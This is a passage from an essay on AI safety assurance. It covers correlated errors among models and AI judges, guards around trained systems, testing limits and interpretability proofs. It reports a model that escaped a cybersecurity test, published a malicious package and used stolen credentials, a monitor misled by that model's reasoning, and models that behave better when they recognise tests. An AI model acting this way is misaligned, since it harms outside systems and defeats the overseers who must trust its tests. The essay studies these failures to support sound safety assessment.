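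Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for causes common to both channels and assuming that the system always fails if such a cause is present. The bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which brings the total in the earlier example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels until p_A and p_B were 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that total would come from doubt about shared causes, which more testing of A does not reduce. Littlewood and Rushby also admit that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, so p_B is largely a matter of judgement.

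Burns and Littlewood extend the result to missed deadlines in computer systems that run continuously. If A misses a deadline once every thousand hours and there is a 1% chance that B can ever miss one, both miss the same deadline at most once every 100,000 hours on average.

A second channel also brings a second source of false alarms. Closing the valve needlessly is only a nuisance for the factory, but a needless shutdown elsewhere can be dangerous. To avoid false alarms, designers may be tempted to make a warning harder to trigger. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device also monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers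 had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this rule was meant to prevent false alarms. They conclude that a simple monitor should check a safety property of the whole system, such as the fuel level in each tank, because a component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

### AI programmers repeat the experiment

AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program very easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents built on 23 AI models and asked each for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

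| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their programs also failed on the same inputs. Many calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the model or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

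Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. Average failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. It is useful, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, as expected if two programs in each of those groups had the same fault. Voting protects well against a single bad version but hardly at all against a mistake that many versions share.

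### AI models that check each other

Developers now often use one AI model to check another's answers, which again relies on the two making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. A checker that compares answers would miss every case where both models gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

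Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The models' verdicts were more accurate when read with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity, than when taken from their written answers. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated between models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose slightly.

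Correlation would matter much more for a safety system, where errors should be rare. If two models each fail on one demand in a thousand and ρ is 0.26, both fail on about 26 demands in 100,000. Adding the second model cuts the system's failure rate by a factor of about four, whereas it would have cut it by a factor of a thousand if the failures were independent. The correlation among such rare errors could be quite different from 0.26, and measuring it would take very many tests.

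Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which models were right.

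Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three are wrong a quarter of the time if the number of wrong models is always odd, but never if it is always even. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models were all wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice what their pairwise correlations predicted. No method of voting or choosing among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of these problems. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of every model. But most of these studies find the same pattern on different tasks, so an assessor should assume that AI models' errors are correlated unless there is good evidence that they are not.

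### Simple guards around trained systems

The asymmetric design looks more promising for trained systems because it doesn't require anyone to understand the complex channel. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends trusting AI components as little as possible and guarding them with less complex systems. Some of these guards may be conventional software that engineers can assure to a high standard, and others may use a different kind of AI from the component they guard.

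Suppose the factory's channel A is the camera and neural network that judge whether the tank is too full, and channel B is still the float. About 460 fillings without a failure support a pfd of 0.01 for the network. If the float has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound for the pair is 10⁻⁴, before adding C and hardware breakdowns. An assessor who doesn't trust the network at all can set p_A to 1 and still claim a bound of 1% for the pair, before the same additions. Neither calculation uses the network's weights or specifications of its parts.

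The product rule applies when the guard is simple enough that someone could plausibly claim it is perfect, as with a device that detects a high liquid level. Similarly, an AI system may plan a company's deliveries while a short conventional program checks that no truck exceeds its weight limit. But a guard that has to stop a car from hitting pedestrians must first recognise them, which probably takes another neural network. Nobody can plausibly claim that such a guard is perfect, so the product rule no longer applies, and the assessor again has two complex channels whose failures are correlated to an unknown degree.

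General-purpose assistants are harder still because, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), correctness is hard to specify or check for many of the tasks people give them. They urge developers to stop trying to align AI models and to engineer safe systems around them instead. This is good advice for the tank, but it is less convincing where, as they say, the checking is likely to need more AI. They want such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". The measured correlations suggest that real difference is hard to achieve. Demonstrating that a checker is more reliable also requires evidence about a trained network, and the guard was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

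## Which testing assumptions fail for trained AI systems

Engineers can test a trained network without understanding its parts. If the usual assumptions hold, 4,603 demands without a failure support a pfd below 0.001 for a language model, as they do for the tank's cut-off. The test inputs must match real use, the oracle must catch the failures, and the system in service must be the one the engineers tested. The system must also behave the same whether or not it is being tested, which engineers take for granted with a float switch. For current language models, and for agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools), there is evidence against all four.

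### Inputs that nobody can list in advance

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers a hypothetical image classifier that correctly identifies 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. A tester who uses 100 dogs and 900 cats reports an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so its accuracy there would be 90.7%.

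A tester can look up the ratio of dogs to cats, but not the mix of requests people will send to a general-purpose assistant. That mix also shifts after release because successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, as Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context*. Minor changes in syntax also switch leading models between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time, according to a finding cited by Levy and Perl (2026) in *Bounding the Black Box*.

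Some users also search for failures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A pfd is an average over the operational profile, but attackers do not sample from that profile. If one ordinary request in a million triggers a failure, an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. A low pfd for ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers, and a safety case needs a separate claim about how hard the failures are to find.

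### Graders that the tested system can mislead

An overflowing tank is easy to see, but judging an agent's work may require reading a record of more than a thousand actions. Developers often give this job to another AI model, and in a recent case this went badly.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

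Anthropic later gave the record of this incident to a monitor, an AI model instructed to flag sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as a simulation in that reasoning, and the monitor accepted this. The monitor would probably have missed the incident, although these percentages don't give exact miss rates because many of the actions were harmless.

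This monitor's errors depended on text written by the system under test, so the same persuasive mistake could get past the monitor every time. Because the errors were not random, more tests would not make up for them. Performance on one incident is also a poor guide to performance on the next. A different classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the actions in another incident.

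Anthropic also had trouble finding the failures. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which was discovered in August. A second search started from 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to a Claude model for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is reassuring only if the reviewing model is reliable.

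### Changes after the test and during it

A security certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration and, as Patel notes, gives no assurance about the next version. With a language model, the configuration includes the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use and the documents it reads. Any of these can change while the weights stay the same.

An untested change in data can do serious damage even in conventional software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. According to Shaw's paraphrase of its initial analysis, the company had validated the code in February and released only data in July.

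New weights can also change behaviour a great deal. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. Test results from the old version would not have revealed this improvement, nor would they have revealed a deterioration.

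Behaviour can also drift within a single run. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. The outcome of one action therefore depends on the actions before it, so a fair trial has to be a whole run. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 4,603 runs would take more than five years of running time, although many copies can run at once.

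### Systems that can tell a test from real use

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest release scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

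These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as closer to real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they measured whether the models can make this judgment, not whether they make it unprompted.

Models sometimes suggest, unprompted, that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite a report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its pre-release tests, gives a significantly higher rate than for earlier models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often remarked on being tested.

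A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written remarks understate how often it recognises one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview therefore includes a measurement based on the model's internal activity, which suggested unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that system card, reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. There was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, though this evidence comes from one model and a fairly crude intervention.

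In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reasoned that the system was real for about 1% of its actions.

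The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, and even then the model searched for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

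Anthropic is unsure how sincere the model's stated belief was. When asked, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply.

A simulated test cannot easily establish how a model acts when it takes its surroundings to be real. In every run of Anthropic's simulated version of the incident that involved severe harm, the model had correctly described something as fake. The company's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by such incidents.

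### Why a clean record cannot rule out a hidden property

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests cannot show the absence of a property that a model conceals during tests. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues only when nobody is checking. By Bayes' theorem,

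odds after the tests = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective).

If the model recognises every test and behaves well in it, both probabilities are 1, and the odds do not change however many tests the assessor runs.

Models do not recognise every test, so testing can still catch some misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction q of real occasions. It recognises a fraction a of tests and always behaves well in those, so it fails only (1 − a)q of all its tests. If q is 0.01 and a is 0.99, it fails one test in 10,000 on average and has a 63% chance of passing 4,603 in a row. That record would normally support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001, but this model's pfd is 0.01, ten times that limit.

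An assessor who knew the value of *a* could correct for it by dividing the bound from the tests by 1 − *a*. But nobody knows *a*, and it cannot be read from Li and colleagues' scores. Tests written by the same team also tend to share the features that reveal they are tests, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise many. The results are then correlated, and more tests of the same kind add little evidence.

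### Certifying a defined region by sampling

Levy and Perl respond to some of these problems by narrowing the claim. A regulator first publicly sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation the certificate covers, ε. The developer then has to show by sampling that the failure rate within ε is no higher than δ.

The sampling method, called RoMA, needs no access to the network's internals. It starts from an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and then takes these steps:

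1. It makes many randomly altered copies within ε, for example with added glare or noise.
2. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

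An extension of RoMA averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. RoMA itself came within 1% of the true figure on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which are small enough for an exact calculation. It took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

That accuracy is useful for modest targets, but not for the emergency braking system in Levy and Perl's example, which has a δ of 10⁻⁹ per hour. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a thousand samples reach only about three. The certificate would therefore depend on the shape of the curve where there is no data.

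Another obstacle is the margin for sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of t with confidence 1 − α requires at least ln(1/α)/(2t²) pictures. At 99% confidence, that is about 23,000 pictures for a margin of 0.01 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of 10⁻⁹. The braking example is an illustration and includes no measurements from a real system. The method also leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes, because it starts from pictures the network gets right.

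The method fits language models less well. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, which rules out a formal certificate, although the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. The scores usually pass the check when words are replaced with others of similar meaning, but the certificate then covers those substitutions, not typing errors. A certificate never covers attackers or inputs outside ε, and every material update requires new sampling. The proposal is best seen as a way to make developers and regulators state exactly what they are claiming.

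### Modelling the operating domain

Wiesbrock addresses the problem of inputs by building the operational profile explicitly. For a driverless train, engineers list what can occur along the line, such as signals, weather and people, and divide each item into classes. They estimate how common each class is and describe how the classes depend on one another, for example that fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. An algorithm combines these estimates into probabilities for whole situations, which the engineers use to draw test cases.

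Standard formulas then give the number of tests needed. Distinguishing a pfd of 0.0005 from one of 0.001, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 31,500 tests. Engineers can also reweight old results to match the model. Either tester of the cat and dog classifier could have got 90.7% this way.

Ideally, engineers keep dividing the classes until every case within a class is equally likely to cause a failure. Wiesbrock concedes that this is barely possible with realistic resources but argues that a rough model is better than none. That is reasonable for a railway, where people can list most of what appears near the track. The developer of an AI assistant could estimate a usage profile from past conversations, but it would go out of date as people found new uses, and attackers would not follow it.

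### Forecasting rare failures from the worst samples

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer a hundred times and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Two queries may both pass a test even though p is one in a hundred for one and one in a billion for the other. A count of failures treats these two results the same because it uses only a pass or a fail from each test. The paper's method extracts more information from each test.

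If a service receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a probability p of one in a million of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Often, though, a few queries account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast the highest p in a larger sample. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top of the range. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

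Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third of its current size, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that accurate and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They also varied a model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers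 to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

This improves on counting because it lets the assessor anticipate failures that no test has yet produced. But the assessor has to assume that the line continues. The study extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires extending it by six. The study also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that users do not adapt to the model. A behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue would not affect the ten highest scores unless the test set happened to include that cue. A behaviour that the model suppresses whenever it detects a test would not affect them either.

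### Claims that tests can and cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu distinguish claims that break down into specified, checkable properties from claims that something is entirely absent from the model. The table follows their division and adds dangerous capabilities, which they discuss separately.

| Claim | Can behavioural tests support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate on a defined task is below a bound | Yes | Testers can sample the task and check the answers |
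| The model has a certain capability | Yes | One clear success proves it |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Only weakly | It may underperform on purpose, or the testers may not have found the right prompt |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | A model that conceals one can leave the same record |
| The model does not deceive | No | The same applies to deception |

Tests are not quite sufficient for the first claim, because it still depends on all four assumptions. But a firm that uses a model to read invoices can satisfy them fairly well. It can draw test cases at random from last month's invoices, have clerks check the answers, and keep the model and its instructions fixed. It can also mix the test invoices into the day's real ones, so the model is unlikely to tell them apart.

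## What can be described and proved from a network's weights

A network with a hidden objective can pass all its tests, but the objective must still be encoded somewhere in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can read all of them and repeat every step of the calculation, which the buyer of an undocumented controller cannot do. Nobody wrote down the network's parts beforehand, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify them from the weights and describe what each one does. With a complete and accurate list of parts, engineers could again base an assurance argument for the whole system on its parts.

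### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total, which gives a single number called its activation. In a language model, the neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use.

Early attempts to describe neurons one at a time went badly. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of an image model in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

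The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network has more concepts, or features, to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. For example, if two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C, the network can assign them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and detect each feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, and the network can treat anything below zero as absent. If B and C occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as few features occur at once, but each neuron helps represent several features, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

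A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It takes the list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + d.

Training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the entries of f). Minimising the first term brings the reconstruction x̂ closer to x, and minimising the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers then look at the texts or pictures that make an entry large and try to name what they have in common. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first finding the features and then describing the circuits, which are the processes by which features interact to produce an output.

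An autoencoder never reconstructs a network's activations exactly, and whatever it leaves out has no description. Autoencoders of different sizes also extract different features from the same network, so there is no single list of parts to check. The usual summary scores often cannot distinguish features the network learned from artefacts of the method. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic reported that its tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

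### The case for reading neurons directly

Several studies in 2026 questioned whether researchers need a second network, such as an autoencoder, to describe a language model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe that computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was a misreading, because no later part of the network reads the combination back out. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole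 is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure of a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI.

Many of a neuron's jobs seem unrelated but have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The estimated percentage depends on what researchers count as one job and on how weak an activation they ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentage a rough indication.

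Anthropic's study of the same subject, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), differs in measuring what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open Llama model activates on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. The study also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a single fact generally represent concepts related to it.

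These results depend partly on the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy positions in the text corrupt the averages the J-lens relies on, and they have built an improved version.

### How much the descriptions account for

In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

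They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair.

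inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The number it needs for each token, a word or piece of a word, rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser, but there is also about twenty times as much to describe. In the model that Goodfire studied, one expert is always active, and the original calculation left it untouched. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai's own check of the 90% figure is still to come.

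Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose some neurons matter for only one token in a million, and switching them off increases the error on that token by ten times the model's average loss. The average then rises by only 0.001%, far below the 2.9% allowance. A description could therefore pass this test while leaving out the behaviour that a safety case is about. Goodfire's examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that this research was originally meant to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, and argues that the choice of texts determines how hard a network is to interpret.

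### Why a description is not a specification

The 2026 results make neurons look much more promising as parts than they did three years earlier. But even if researchers described every neuron in the factory's camera network, the descriptions wouldn't specify what each neuron must do. A sensor's specification requires it to signal within one second of the liquid reaching the mark, so a sensor that takes three seconds is faulty. Suppose a neuron's description reads "responds to a bright line near the top of the tank". If the neuron fails to respond to such a line, the description is wrong, but the neuron isn't faulty, because nobody required it to respond.

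The description also doesn't say how strong the response is or when it holds, so an engineer cannot calculate what the network will do when a thousand such neurons combine. Recovering 73% of one neuron's effect with an English sentence is impressive, but descriptions that left 27% of every component's effect unexplained would be useless in a fault tree unless someone could bound what the unexplained part might do.

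The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to describe models completely. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now prioritises research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

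### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A partial description of a network can still support a guarantee if someone works out the most harm the undescribed part could do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that perform a very simple task, picking the largest of K numbers (Max-of-K). In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 small networks from different random starting points, and these were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

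The network has only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the range of numbers, so doubling the range takes 32 times as much.

The researchers looked for a shorter proof by working out how the networks solve the task. Each network has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to each number in the input. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 20, 30, 31, then 31 gets about 77% of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network outputs 31. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average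 accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

This explanation becomes a proof in four steps:

1. Split the network's calculation into the attention weights, the copying and a small direct contribution from the last number.
2. Use the explanation to group the inputs, so that one calculation covers many of them.
3. For everything the explanation leaves out, assume the values that would hurt accuracy most.
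4. Count the inputs on which the right answer still wins. Their share of all inputs is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

In one proof, the groups come from sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the network handles all the relevant simple sequences correctly in the worst case, it also handles the sequences that mix them correctly. The computation needed for this proof grows with the cube of the range. Shorter proofs compare fewer numbers at a time and make more worst-case assumptions.

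| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder worst-case step | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The bound is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because a wrong explanation cannot produce a strong guarantee by sounding plausible.

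The mathematical part of the proofs holds for any network of the same design, and a program calculates the bound for a particular set of weights. After an update, engineers could rerun the program to get a valid bound for the new version, whereas they would have to build a new test record from scratch. The new bound could be much weaker if the updated network worked differently.

As evidence of reliability, though, the proofs are still weaker than ordinary testing. The cubic proof guarantees only that the network fails on at most 4.7% of inputs. A few thousand random tests of a typical network from this experiment would show with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. The proof's bound is certain, but for a claim like the tank's, the much lower bound from testing is more useful.

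### Why small unexplained errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify error with no structure they can describe as the main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of 0.5, and a hundred unexplained pieces of the network each shift the margin by 0.01. If the shifts are random in direction, they typically add up to about 0.1, and the right answer still wins. But a proof has to allow for all of them reducing the margin, by a total of 1.0, so it can't guarantee the answer. In the worst of the variants they tabulate, a crude treatment of the unexplained pieces reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, although the networks are almost always right.

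Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, expresses the problem for a whole language model as a theorem, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. A language model is a stack of blocks. Suppose someone replaces each block i with a simpler version whose output differs from the original's by at most εᵢ on every input, and suppose block j can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lⱼ. The output of the whole stack then differs by at most

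the sum over i of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for all later blocks j).

This is the kind of argument engineers want, from the parts to the whole. If no block magnifies differences in its input, errors of 0.001 in each of 20 blocks add up to at most 0.02. If every block can double those differences, the limit on the total error rises to about 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

Andric applied BlockCert to three real models, the largest with about three billion parameters. The method gives each block a replacement and a certificate that records how closely the replacement matches the original, using figures anyone can recompute. But the replacements are copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so the close match shows that the copying worked without explaining what the blocks do. The certificates also cover only the prompts that Andric ran, and one test on GPT-2 used just two prompts.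 The theorem requires error limits that hold for every input, and Andric says nobody can currently supply them for a real language model. BlockCert is best seen as a format for certificates that could one day hold real explanations.

### Estimating a failure that no sample contains

Much of the difficulty comes from demanding certainty. An assessor can manage with a good estimate, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is trying to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. This is the most direct attempt to get past the limit on testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as follows. For a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a precisely stated property C of outputs, estimate

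P(C holds for M(x)), with x drawn from D,

when this probability is far smaller than one over the number of affordable samples.

The researchers used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The event was the model choosing one particular token as its next output. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never produce the event.

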